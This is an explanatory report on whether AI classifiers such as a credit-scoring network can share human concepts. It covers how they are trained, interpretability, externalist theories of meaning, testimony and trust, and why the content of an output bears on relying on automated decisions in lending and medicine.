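# Whether AI systems can share human concepts, and what that means for trusting automated decisions in lending, sentencing and medicine

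## What would it mean for a machine to share a human concept?

Banks, courts and hospitals use computer programs that classify people and things, labelling a borrower high risk, for example, or a mole malignant. Staff who act on these labels usually take the words to mean what they mean in ordinary speech. Whether they are right to do so is a question in the philosophy of language and mind, and it matters in practice because a shared meaning might be one reason to rely on the output. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) approach the question through an invented case.

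Lucie applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. She gives the bank her social media passwords and lets it fetch her credit score. Within minutes the bank turns her down because her score is 550, which counts as very poor. No person was directly involved in the decision. The score came from SmartCredit, an artificial neural network (a program made up of many small, connected calculating units). The bank can immediately tell Lucie that 550 represents her creditworthiness, but it has much more trouble explaining what makes the number a measure of creditworthiness, or whether her low income, her old late card payments or the French film fans she follows on Twitter lowered it.

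### Training a credit-scoring network

SmartCredit turns a list of about 100,000 numbers into one number between 1 and 1000. The inputs describe a person's age, address, bank balance, tax returns, liked posts and followed accounts. They enter a first layer of units, called neurons. Each neuron applies a mathematical function to what it receives and passes the result to every neuron in the next layer. Each connection has a weight, which sets how much of the result gets through. Suppose two neurons output 10 and 2. A neuron in the next layer that weights the 10 at 0.9 and the 2 at 0.1 receives 9.2, while a neighbour with the weights swapped receives 2.8. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, and so about 150,000 weights, and before training its output does not assess anyone.

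To train the program, the designers collect millions of old cases. Each case pairs a person's data with a label, which is the score a human credit assessor once gave that person. The program produces its own score for a case, and the error measures how far that score is from the label. If the assessor gave 700, the program produces 400, and the designers use the squared difference, a common choice, the error is 300², or 90,000. The program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η(∂E/∂w), where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many rounds, the program's scores are close to the assessors' scores for the old cases and, if all goes well, close to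 what an assessor would have given a new applicant.

Nothing in this procedure is specific to credit. Cappelen and Dever point out that the same starting network, trained on other data, could have become a program for guessing people's politics or favourite films. Anything that connects the output to credit comes from outside the arithmetic, mainly from the labels and the people who chose them.

The bank in the story wants to detect creditworthiness, roughly how likely a person is to repay, but the labels record what assessors thought. Creditworthiness is the target property, and an assessor's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Training cannot correct a bad proxy. If the assessors marked down everyone from a certain street for no good reason, a network that does the same gets a lower error score than one that does not.

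### Why the calculation is hard to read

The bank lets Lucie watch the computation. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that has to do with her loan. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole amounts to an assessment. The computation is hard to interpret partly because each application sets off millions of operations. There is also no guarantee that any single neuron corresponds to a factor a loan officer would recognise, such as a missed payment.

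Researchers long thought that neurons in real networks mixed unrelated things. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such evidence. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata thinks this neuron detects pointy objects, since it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. By 2023 Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that short descriptions fit neurons well, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the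 Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this gives a complete picture, since neurons may do something together that none of them does alone. A full account of a large network remains far off, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how the team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted from that goal to nearer-term safety work.

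So the bank in the story may be too pessimistic about what it could tell Lucie. But reading the network's neurons would mostly help show which facts about her counted. It would not obviously settle what makes 550 a measure of creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever compare the network with a brain. Brain cells pass electrical impulses to one another, and nothing in the brain looks like a meaning, yet people's words mean things. So being unable to read a network's insides is poor evidence that its output is meaningless. And without some theory of meaning, even a perfect map of the weights would not show that the number is about Lucie's ability to repay rather than the habits of old assessors.

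### Four ways to share a concept

A concept is what a thinker or system uses to sort things into a kind and to reason about that kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* gives the example of "is red" and the German "ist rot", two phrases that express one concept, which any number of people can have. The content of an output or a thought is what it represents, which is why it can be true or false. "This mole is malignant" represents the mole as malignant, and is false if the mole is harmless. Reference is narrower than content. It is the thing or property in the world that a word or concept picks out, as the word "malignant" picks out malignancy.

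An oncologist and a patient can both talk about cancer while understanding it differently. The oncologist knows about mutations, staging and many tumour types. The patient thinks of cancer as a single disease that spreads, remembers an aunt who died of it, and wrongly believes that a knock on the arm can cause it. Yet when the patient asks "Is it cancer?" and the oncologist says no, the oncologist has answered the patient's question. So they share a concept in some sense, and there are at least four senses in which they might.

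In the plainest sense, two people share a concept if their concepts refer to the same thing. Their concepts can refer to the same disease even if one of them is badly informed about it. The usual explanation is externalism, the view that content depends partly on a speaker's history, surroundings and community.

Concepts with the same reference can still differ in what philosophers call cognitive significance. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance for a thinker when it is obvious to that thinker, without checking, that both are about the same thing. For example, doctors also call cancer a "malignant neoplasm". A patient who hears that term may sensibly ask, "But is it cancer?", while an oncologist would not need to ask. This definition compares concepts held by a single thinker. Applying it between two people, let alone between a person and a program, requires further theory.

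A conception is the body of beliefs, images and examples that someone attaches to a concept. The oncologist's and the patient's conceptions of cancer differ greatly, and only the patient's includes the aunt and the knock on the arm. Conceptions also change all the time. The patient will leave the clinic with a better conception of cancer but will still have the same concept.

Finally, two thinkers may sort cases in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (2004) observes that psychologists routinely count a creature as having the concept of a dog if it can tell dogs from other things. By that standard, a good classifier would easily qualify as having the concept of cancer, but the patient hardly would, since people without training probably couldn't tell cancerous moles from harmless ones in photographs.

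That result is a reason to be suspicious of the test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a concept applies to from what a thinker uses to sort cases. The patient refers to cancer but cannot sort cases of it. The test can also fail in the opposite way, because two concepts can agree on every case in a collection yet refer to different properties if the collection lacks the cases on which they would differ. If the assessors happened to judge every past applicant correctly, a SmartCredit that tracked ability to repay would score those files the same as one that tracked the assessors' opinions.

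### Why concepts have to be shareable

Philosophers mostly agree that people must be able to share concepts in at least one of these senses. *Are Concepts Public?* (Lalumera, 2005) sets out an argument from Fodor for this. If everybody's concept of water were different, the generalisation that thirsty people seek water would be true of only one person, because nobody else would ever have wanted water. Its meaning would also change with each person who stated it. Psychology would have no generalisations about what people believe and want, and people in conversation would have no common subject.

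Disagreement depends on a common subject too. According to Misenheimer in *The Publicity of Concepts*, whether two people really disagree or are talking past one another often depends on whether they share a thought, and so whether they share the concepts that make it up. Suppose a loan officer at the bank has known Lucie for years and considers her a good risk. The officer contradicts SmartCredit only if its output of 550 is about creditworthiness. If the number is about how assessors used to score people like Lucie, the officer and the output can both be correct, and the bank would be wrong to treat one as overruling the other.

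Lalumera distinguishes three degrees to which two people might share a concept. Their concepts might have the same reference and exactly the same "cognitive content", a broad term for whatever can distinguish two concepts of one thing. They might have the same reference and similar cognitive content, or only the same reference. Fodor's argument assumes the strongest of these, but Lalumera thinks the weakest is enough for communication to begin. If two people each have some means of keeping track of the Eiffel Tower, they can talk about it, whatever pictures and facts each of them associates with it. Their conceptions then become similar as they exchange information. Misenheimer objects that similarity between concepts is not enough for sharing them, but this does not obviously apply to Lalumera's minimum, which requires the reference to be identical.

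### Holism

Holism about meaning makes concepts hard to share even between human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines it as the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, so that a change in any one changes all the rest. The usual argument for it starts from the idea that a word's meaning lies in the beliefs people express with it or the inferences they draw with it. These connect "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala", "koala" to "Australia", and eventually each word to the whole language. A holist can grant that some of these inferences look more central than others, but it has proved very difficult to draw a principled line between those that belong to a word's meaning and those that do not, and without a line they all belong. Holism also seems to follow if a word's meaning is its pattern of occurrence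 in a body of text, an idea that philosophers associate with large language models.

Strict holism has awkward consequences. The patient believes that a knock can cause cancer and the oncologist does not, so on this view they mean different things by "cancer" and are not disagreeing. The patient also cannot change their mind about this, because the new belief would give the word a new meaning.

Under strict holism, SmartCredit cannot share a concept that depends on beliefs about houses, wages or debt, because it has no such beliefs. But Lucie and the loan officer cannot share one either, since they surely differ in some belief or other. Holists usually reply that people mean nearly the same things because their beliefs largely overlap. This would allow the two humans to share a concept while still excluding SmartCredit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt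 it. A person who has never been to Omaha may have almost no beliefs about it in common with someone who grew up there, yet the two can still discuss the city. And counting overlapping beliefs requires assuming that the words in them mean the same for both people, which holism denies. Lalumera instead bases similarity on things that are not themselves concepts, such as stored images and perceptions. That may well help with the concept of a dog, but it is harder to see how it would help with creditworthiness, which nobody perceives.

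Other replies make meaning depend less on one person's beliefs. One holds that only the beliefs that matter in a given conversation count, so two people discussing sugar for their coffee need only agree that it is sweet and what it looks like. Another holds that the beliefs of the community or its experts fix the meaning, though experts change their minds too. The reply most relevant to machines splits meaning into two parts: a narrow part, which is the thinker's own inferences, and a wide part, which is what the word refers to. Even if holism is true of the narrow part, two people can still contradict each other because the wide part is the same. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore asked what links the two parts, and why a word couldn't have all the inferences of "water" but refer to the number four. Such a mismatch seems far-fetched in people, but it is a serious worry with a program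 that prints "high risk", because readers may give the phrase its usual associations while the score behind it tracks something else.

Reference is thus the part of meaning that very different thinkers are most likely to share, and it is also the part that determines whether an output about Lucie is true. From here on, this report will say that a machine shares a human concept if it has a concept with the same reference. SmartCredit shares the concept of creditworthiness if its scores are about creditworthiness, however strangely it computes them. The report treats shared sorting separately, as part of reliability, which is how often a system's outputs are right about the target property in the conditions where people use it. It discusses shared conceptions, under that name, where people want reasons as well as verdicts. To explain Lucie's score of 550 in terms she could follow or dispute,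 a system would need some of the beliefs about income and debt that she and the loan officer share.

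## Why would shared concepts justify relying on an automated decision?

After the refusal, Lucie has three questions for the bank, which Cappelen and Dever use to separate problems that people easily run together.

The question "What does 550 mean?" is about the content of the score. The answer might be that Lucie's creditworthiness is very poor, or only that an assessor would have rated her that way. Answering "What makes it mean that?" requires a metasemantics, a theory of what gives words, thoughts and outputs their content. Such a theory would have to identify facts about SmartCredit, such as its training or the bank's use of it, and explain why they give the score this content and not a similar one. Most people know what "Tuesday" means without having such a theory. The question "What considerations led to it?" is about the reasons for the score. Answering it requires a theory that identifies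 content inside the network as well as in its output, and distinguishes considerations that support the score from events that merely helped to cause it.

### The argument

Cappelen and Dever think that the content of the score bears on whether the bank should act on it. In steps, the argument is:

1. People who use a system's output treat it as a reason to believe that someone or something has a certain property. The bank takes 550 as a reason to believe that Lucie is a poor credit risk, and a clinic takes "malignant" as a reason to believe that a mole is cancerous.
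2. The output warrants that belief only if it concerns that property.
3. If the system shares the concept of the property, its outputs are true or false of the property. Its errors are then errors about that property, and its test results are evidence of how well it judges that property.
4. So a shared concept goes some way towards justifying reliance on the output.

Cappelen and Dever claim only "some way", and the steps support nothing stronger. An output can be about the right property and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose SmartCredit's scores are about creditworthiness, but people with scores above 800 default as often as people with scores below 400. The bank can then conclude that the program is bad at judging creditworthiness. If the scores were about assessors' opinions, the same results might only show that the assessors were bad at judging creditworthiness, and the program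 could have matched their opinions perfectly.

The weak point is the word "concerns" in step 2, which can be read in two ways. On the looser reading, an output concerns a property if the property affects it, as the fuel level moves the needle of a fuel gauge. A driver who knows this can learn from the needle how much fuel is left. Step 2 is hard to deny on this reading, but a system could satisfy it without having any concepts. On the stricter reading, an output concerns a property only if it represents the property, and step 2 is then controversial. The philosopher Mallory argues that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and that people engage with them in a kind of make-believe, yet can gain knowledge from them. *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* likewise allows that people can use such outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. If this is right, an output can warrant a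 belief about a property it does not represent.

### Content and reasons

Cappelen and Dever discuss a position of this kind, which they call No-Content-Just-Evidence. On this view, SmartCredit's score for Lucie has no content, and the bank draws conclusions from it as a doctor does from a rash. Cappelen and Dever object that the bank then can't justify the score. When Lucie asks for a justification, she wants support for a claim, such as the claim that she is unlikely to repay, but a score without content expresses no claim. The support would normally consist of further claims, for instance that she paid her card bills late. If the network's inner states have no content either, the network contains only numbers and no such claims.

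The bank can itself claim that Lucie is unlikely to repay, and justify the claim by citing the score and SmartCredit's record, much as a doctor justifies a diagnosis of measles by citing the rash. That reply seems right, and it makes the objection less damaging. But the bank could not then tell Lucie why SmartCredit judged her unlikely to repay, because on this view SmartCredit did not judge anything.

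The objection also assumes that reasons are contents. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge in a footnote that this is controversial. Many philosophers think that reasons are facts. On this view, the fact that Lucie paid late would count against lending to her even if nothing represented it. But for this to be SmartCredit's reason, and not just a reason, the network would presumably have to represent the late payments or at least respond to them in the right way.

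Cappelen and Dever admit that giving the score a content does not yet give Lucie the reasons for it, although in some countries the law entitles her to an explanation. Suppose everyone agrees that 550 means that her creditworthiness is very poor, and the score rises to 600 when the bank deletes the French film fans from her data. She now knows one cause of her low score. Whether that cause was also a reason depends on whether something in the network represents, say, that people who follow such accounts tend to repay badly. A theory of content can explain how a network could represent this, but someone still has to find out whether this network does.

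### An example: default and loss

Two concepts can apply to almost the same cases and still justify different decisions. Cappelen and Dever compare a system that detects defaults with one that detects costly defaults. A variation on their example, with invented numbers, makes the difference easier to see.

A bank has 1,000 mortgage applicants. "Will default" is true of those who would fail to repay as agreed, and "will be unprofitable" is true of those on whom the bank would lose money. The two usually apply to the same applicants. But some borrowers default after years of paying interest, and the sale of the house covers the remaining debt, so the bank still makes a profit. Others repay so early that the interest does not cover the bank's costs.

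| | Bank would lose money | Bank would not lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 80 | 20 |
| Would repay | 30 | 870 |

Suppose a program labels 110 of a bank's 1,000 applicants "high risk", and these are exactly the applicants on whom the bank would lose money. A loan officer who takes the label to mean "will default", and its absence to mean "will repay", is right about 950 applicants and may well be satisfied. But the officer is wrong about 30 of the 110 flagged applicants, who would have repaid in full, and about 20 of the 100 future defaulters, who were not flagged.

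Say Lucie is one of the 30. If the bank understands that she will be unprofitable, it can offer her the loan with a fee for early repayment. It will refuse her if it believes she will default, and perhaps give her pointless advice to reduce her debts. The misreading can also harm the 20 defaulters without a flag. The bank can expect to profit from them, but if it tells them they can afford the mortgage, they may lose their homes.

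The content of "high risk" also determines what counts as a fault in the program. If it means "will default", the program has made 50 mistakes and its designers should retrain it, but if it means "will be unprofitable", the program has made none and the officer should learn what the label means. If the bank then introduced a fee that made the 30 early repayers profitable without changing who defaults, a perfect detector of losses would flag 30 fewer people, while a perfect detector of defaults would flag the same people as before.

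A defender of No-Content-Just-Evidence could answer that the bank does not need to settle what the flag means. It can record that 80 of the 110 flagged applicants, or 73%, default and that all 110 lose it money. These records support predictions while conditions stay the same, but they are out of date once the bank introduces the fee. If the bank knew what the flag meant, it could at least tell which of the new outputs were errors.

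### Sharing a concept and being reliable

Whether a system shares a concept and whether it is reliable are separate matters, and there are cases of every combination.

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the concept | An experienced pathologist who means cancer by "cancer" and is usually right | A trainee who means cancer by "cancer" and often misdiagnoses it |
| Does not share the concept | A canary in a mine, which collapses when carbon monoxide builds up | A coin that a doctor tosses to decide whether a mole is malignant |

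A shared concept is not enough to justify relying on a decision. A medical trainee who shares the concept of cancer can still call a harmless mole malignant. That is a false statement about cancer, so a supervisor can contradict it and explain the mistake, but no patient should have surgery on the trainee's word alone.

Miners took canaries underground because carbon monoxide overcomes a small bird sooner than a person. The bird had no concept of poisonous gas, but the miners were still right to leave when it fell off its perch. Medicine has a similar case. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) used food rewards to train pigeons to tell benign from malignant breast tissue in microscope images. The birds became good at this, even with images they had not seen before. They did much worse with suspicious masses in mammograms, where they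 memorised the training images but could not classify new ones.

The pigeons less clearly belong in the same cell as the canary. They have the concept of malignant tissue by the sorting test that Fodor attributes to psychologists, but it seems more natural to say that they learned what malignant tissue looks like without any concept of disease. An externalist might object that their pecks are about malignancy because human diagnoses determined when they got food.

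The canary is evidence against the claim that a shared concept is necessary, but it is not conclusive. People understand how the gas affects the bird, and its collapse calls for one obvious response. A bank has no comparable understanding of SmartCredit and draws many conclusions from a score. A good record might make up for this, and some philosophers think reliability is enough, but someone has to establish that reliability. *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?* (2022) argues that nobody can attribute to deep learning systems the level of reliability people expect of a medical device.

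### Instruments, testimony and trust

The miners use the canary as an instrument, whereas a patient takes the pathologist's word. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) reviews what philosophers have thought is required for beliefs based on instruments and for beliefs based on testimony. According to Keith Lehrer, someone who learns from a microscope must accept that the instrument and the theory behind it are trustworthy. According to Ernest Sosa, correct readings give the user more reason to rely on later ones. Neither account requires the instrument to have concepts, but the user has to know what its readings indicate. A bank that treats SmartCredit as a gauge must therefore work out for itself what a reading of 550 indicates.

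With testimony, the speaker's words supply the content, but philosophers usually demand more of a speaker than of a gauge. On the common view, as Freiman summarises it, a testifier must intend to tell the hearer something, be answerable for its truth, and be someone the hearer can trust. Elizabeth Fricker therefore classes automated railway station announcements as fake testimony. Christopher Green disagrees. He argues that a belief from a machine can have the same content and standing as one from a person, and that the hearer forms it in the same way. Freiman thinks Green's view blurs the difference between people and machines, and proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for what people learn from machines that communicate in sentences.

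People already treat chatbots much like speakers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people treat a chatbot's statements about facts as claims from an informant rather than readings from a thermometer, but dismiss its statements about its own inner states.

Much of the dispute is about whether machines can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements: an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with the asserter must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. One trained further for correctness may meet it, but nobody can sanction the model for a falsehood. Others are more lenient. *Chatting with Bots* classes chatbots as "proto-assertors", and Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, holds that machine outputs satisfy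 some conceptions of assertion more fully than others.

The argument from shared concepts does not depend on whether AI systems can make assertions. A map can be wrong about a coastline without asserting anything or being blamed for the error. In the same way, SmartCredit's score could be false of Lucie even if SmartCredit cannot make assertions. She would still want someone to answer for it. Butlin and Viebahn's idea of proxy assertion helps here, since it holds that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf. The bank would then be asserting, through the score, that Lucie is a poor risk. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that people cannot make sense of their exchanges with chatbots unless they hold the chatbots themselves to what they say. That objection has less force for a program that prints a number and does not hold conversations.

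Content alone is also not enough to make a statement good evidence. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) applies two conditions from the study of testimony, reference and causation, to chatbots' denials that they are conscious. The stock wording of these denials was almost absent from the models' initial training text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used later. So even if a denial refers to consciousness, the example dialogues may explain it better than any fact about the model's mind. Similarly, SmartCredit's score could refer to creditworthiness and yet be low because the old assessors disliked Lucie's street. A shared concept would satisfy the reference condition but would not show that the causation condition is met.

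*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that language models inherit the products of human testimony without having the standing of a speaker. This inheritance supports their outputs only if training preserves the corrections that bring statements closer to the truth. Likewise, if the assessors revised their scores when borrowers defaulted, SmartCredit seems to benefit only if its training data included the revised scores.

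Trust is usually thought to involve more than reliance. People rely on gauges, but a patient who trusts a doctor also expects the doctor to care about the patient's interests. The ethicist Joshua Hatherley argued that medical AI cannot properly be trusted if trust requires the motives that people look for in one another. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that he wrongly assumes trust holds only between humans. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains that, in their account, "simple trust" is a willingness to rely on an agent without much thought, while "reflective trust" means giving up control of a decision only after assessing how reliable the agent is at the task. A machine could qualify for reflective trust without sharing anyone's concepts. But the assessor must first define the task, and as the mortgage example shows, detecting defaults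 and detecting losses are different tasks.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs and proposes basing trust on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and behaviour that shows intellectual virtues. Falsifiability still depends on content, at least if it applies to the outputs themselves, because an output has to represent something before anyone can show that it is false.

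## How could a machine come to mean "high risk" or "cancer"?

Before training, SmartCredit's output isn't about anything. If its score is later about Lucie's creditworthiness, something must have given it that content. Most philosophers who think this could happen look for its source outside the network, in its training, its makers and the people around it. They are applying externalism, a view philosophers developed in the 1970s to explain how people can talk about things they barely understand.

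### Externalism in people

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name need not refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives an example in his style. Luke, a logic student, has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. His text is about Peano, and it is plainly false. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's belief, it would refer to Gödel and the text would be true.

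Kripke explains this by a chain of use. Someone gives a baby a name, in what Kripke called an initial baptism. Other people pick up the name, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Luke's use of the name traces back through such a chain to Peano, and his ignorance does not break it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains why Kripke included the intention. Someone who names a dog after Castro got the name from talk about the Cuban leader but intends to use it for the dog, so a new chain begins.

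Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has dealt with. Putnam also observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. They are still wrong if they call an elm a beech, because they use each word for whatever tree the experts use it for.

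Tyler Burge extended this from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient who has had arthritis for years tells a doctor that it has spread to the thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient has a false belief about arthritis, and gives it up when the doctor explains. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and the same experiences, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes some in the thigh. There the patient's belief would be about that wider group, and might well be true. Nothing inside the patient differs between the two cases, so the content of the belief must depend partly on how other people use the word.

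In these cases, a speaker can refer to something with hardly any true beliefs about it and no ability to recognise it. Machines often lack both, so this suggests they might still be able to refer. But each case also relies on something a network may not have, such as an intention to follow earlier speakers or a willingness to accept correction.

### From baptism to training

Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke's theory and find that it fits SmartCredit badly. Nobody pointed at creditworthiness and introduced an output for it, and the network has no intention to use its outputs the way anyone else did. Cappelen and Dever conclude that some features of Kripke's theory are specific to humans rather than essential to meaning, so they don't take the poor fit to show that SmartCredit's outputs have no content.

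They call their remedy anthropocentric abstraction. It means taking a theory that works for people, asking what each part does, and looking for something non-human that does the same. For example, a baptism connects a word with a thing through contact with that thing, and an intention keeps later uses of the word connected to earlier ones. There may be other ways to make each of these connections.

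In a network, Cappelen and Dever propose, training can do the connecting. Applied to a simple version of SmartCredit that prints "high risk" or "low risk", the idea works roughly like this:

1. The designers collect past borrowers, some high risk and some not, and label them accordingly.
2. Training adjusts the weights until one output goes with the label "high risk" and the other with "low risk".
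3. This anchors the first output to the property that the "high risk" labels mark.
4. When the bank later runs the program on Lucie, the output keeps this content, because it comes from the weights that training produced.

The fixed weights thus play the role that the speaker's intention plays in Kripke's chain. The network's output can be about credit risk even if the network has no understanding of debt, just as Luke can refer to Peano without knowing what Peano did. Even a badly wrong assessment of Lucie can still be an assessment of her credit risk.

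Step 3 is difficult because SmartCredit's labels reflect the assessors' opinions better than they reflect creditworthiness. Baptisms have a similar problem. A parent who points at a baby and says "Giuseppe" is also pointing at a nose, a blanket and a member of the human species. The name refers to the baby because that is what the parent intends to name. The designers' intentions could likewise determine what SmartCredit's output is about. They used the assessors' scores because they wanted a measure of creditworthiness. This is a reasonable answer, but if designers' intentions were always enough, a firm could train a network on almost any labels and its output would be about whatever the firm had hoped to detect.

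### Wrong labels and invented borrowers

Cappelen and Dever think a theory of anchoring could answer several further questions in different ways, including whether mislabelled cases change the property.

The natural rule is that a network's output stands for the property that explains most of its training labels, even if some labels are wrong. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong label for one borrower in a hundred. Under this rule, the output still means "high risk" rather than "high risk or mislabelled by the clerk", so a network that learns to reproduce one of the clerk's mistakes has made an error about credit risk. Similarly, people who first used the word "gold" for the metal in a tray would have named gold even if a few of the pieces were fool's gold.

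Systematic mistakes are harder to set aside. If the assessors marked down everyone from Lucie's street, the wrong labels have something in common too, and "what the assessors considered high risk" explains the labels better than "high risk" does. On a theory where the machine's output means whatever best explains the labels, it would mean "what the assessors considered high risk". The theory could avoid this by giving weight to the designers' purposes or by favouring properties that matter outside the training set. Either choice needs a defence, and the mistakes in real training data, which later sections discuss, are often systematic.

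Invented cases raise a different problem. Designers short of data might add borrowers who never existed. An invented borrower neither repays nor defaults, so these cases give the network no contact with real credit risk. A handful of them among millions of real ones seems harmless. But if the designers made up every case, a strict causal theory would imply that the output does not refer to anything. A looser theory could allow the output to be connected to credit risk through the designers, who know real borrowers and wrote the cases to match. The looser theory has some plausibility, because children learn the word "tiger" from picture books about tigers that never lived.

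### Does the scoring rule matter?

Training reduces a program's error, which designers can measure in more than one way. Cappelen and Dever ask whether the choice of measure could affect what the program's outputs mean. They compare two common scoring rules for programs that output probabilities.

Let p be the probability that a program gave to a default that then happened. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for both possible outcomes. Default should have received 1 and got p, while repayment should have received 0 and got 1 − p. So

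Brier score = (1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² = 2(1 − p)²

Log loss uses only the probability of what actually happened. With logarithms to base 10,

log loss = −log₁₀ p

A low score is better under both rules. The penalties for two very bad predictions are:

| Probability given to a default that happened | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.9960 | 3 |

The second prediction is ten times more confident in the wrong direction. Its Brier score is less than 2% worse, but its log loss is 50% worse, because log loss has no upper limit while the Brier score can't exceed 2.

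The difference can change which program comes out of training. Take two programs that do equally well on everyone except ten borrowers, all of whom defaulted:

| | Probability for nine of the defaulters | Probability for the tenth | Total Brier score | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 2.18 | 3.41 |
| Program B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.34 | 1.87 |

A scores better on the Brier score because it is closer on the nine. B scores better on log loss because it is less badly wrong about the tenth. The two rules rank the programs differently only because neither program fits the data perfectly. A program that gave 1 to every defaulter and 0 to everyone else would have a penalty of zero under both rules. No program can do this when some borrowers default and others with identical files don't, but both rules still give the lowest total penalty to a program that assigns each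 group of borrowers with identical files its actual default rate.

It would be odd if A and B meant different things by their outputs, since they learned from the same labels and have the same target answers. Two doctors can both mean cancer by "cancer" even if one worries much more about missing a case. The choice between these two rules therefore seems to affect how reliable a program is, not what its output refers to.

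The choice of error measure can also affect what a network's output represents. Suppose three assessors gave identical files scores of 400, 500 and 900. A network that minimises the squared error will output their mean, 600. A network that minimises the absolute error will output the middle score, 500. Both fit the labels as well as their error measures allow, but the first output represents the assessors' average opinion and the second their median opinion. So at least for systems like SmartCredit that output a number on a scale, a theory of content must take some account of the error measure.

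### Knowledge as a tie-breaker

Cappelen and Dever need a way to choose among the many possible accounts of content, so they adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Eklund reports in *AI and Alien Languages* that they take Williamson's principle to favour the account on which the speakers being interpreted know the most. It is doubtful that SmartCredit knows anything, so they hold that the right account of the content of its outputs is the one that gives its interpreters, such as the bank, the most knowledge.

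The mortgage program in the previous section shows how this could work. A loan officer who reads its flag as "will be unprofitable" is right about every applicant, while one who reads it as "will default" is sometimes wrong. A lucky guess is not knowledge, but if the flag matches unprofitability by more than chance, the first reading gives the officer more knowledge, so the tie-breaker favours it.

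The principle weakens the argument that shared concepts justify reliance. If SmartCredit's score is about creditworthiness only because people learn about creditworthiness by reading it that way, they need evidence that the score is reliable before they can say what it is about. The shared concept then adds little to that evidence. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts under the principle, because interpreters want to know different things. The bank might learn most by reading 550 as a measure of creditworthiness, while a regulator investigating prejudice among the old assessors might learn most by reading it as a record of their opinions.

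Matti Eklund objects to how Cappelen and Dever fit the principle of knowledge maximisation into their theory. Cappelen and Dever hold that different languages can get their meanings in different ways, so one metasemantics (an account of how words get their meanings) might be right for English and another for an AI system. They use knowledge maximisation to explain what makes a metasemantics right for a given system, and call it a "meta-metasemantic" principle. But then someone can ask what makes that principle the right one, and the same question arises for each further answer. Cappelen and Dever accept that the questions never end, and see only a practical limit on how many of them people can study.

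Eklund thinks the problem is worse than that. A metasemantics is supposed to determine what things mean. If something must determine the metasemantics, and something else must determine that, then 550 means what it does only because of an endless chain of facts, each depending on the next. Many philosophers think such a chain is impossible. Eklund's simpler suggestion is that knowledge maximisation is a general theory of meaning that applies to every possible language. More specific theories, for English or for SmartCredit, follow from it in particular circumstances. A general truth does not bring about its instances, so no regress arises.

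Cappelen and Dever could accept this view and keep most of what they say about SmartCredit. But a general theory also has to work for people. If interpreters' knowledge fixed content everywhere, what Lucie means by her own words would depend on what her listeners could learn from them. That is hard to believe, especially of someone whom everybody misunderstands. Williamson's original version avoids this result, but it is less useful for a program that may not know anything.

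Eklund also doubts that we need AI to show that existing theories are too narrow, because Donald Davidson's Swampman already does so. Swampman is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being who comes into existence by chance and has no evolutionary past. A theory that makes evolution necessary for thought implies that Swampman has no thoughts, which many philosophers find unacceptable. Eklund considers Swampman a better example than an AI system because he is so much like us, whereas a sceptic can always reply that treating a program's outputs as meaningful is merely convenient.

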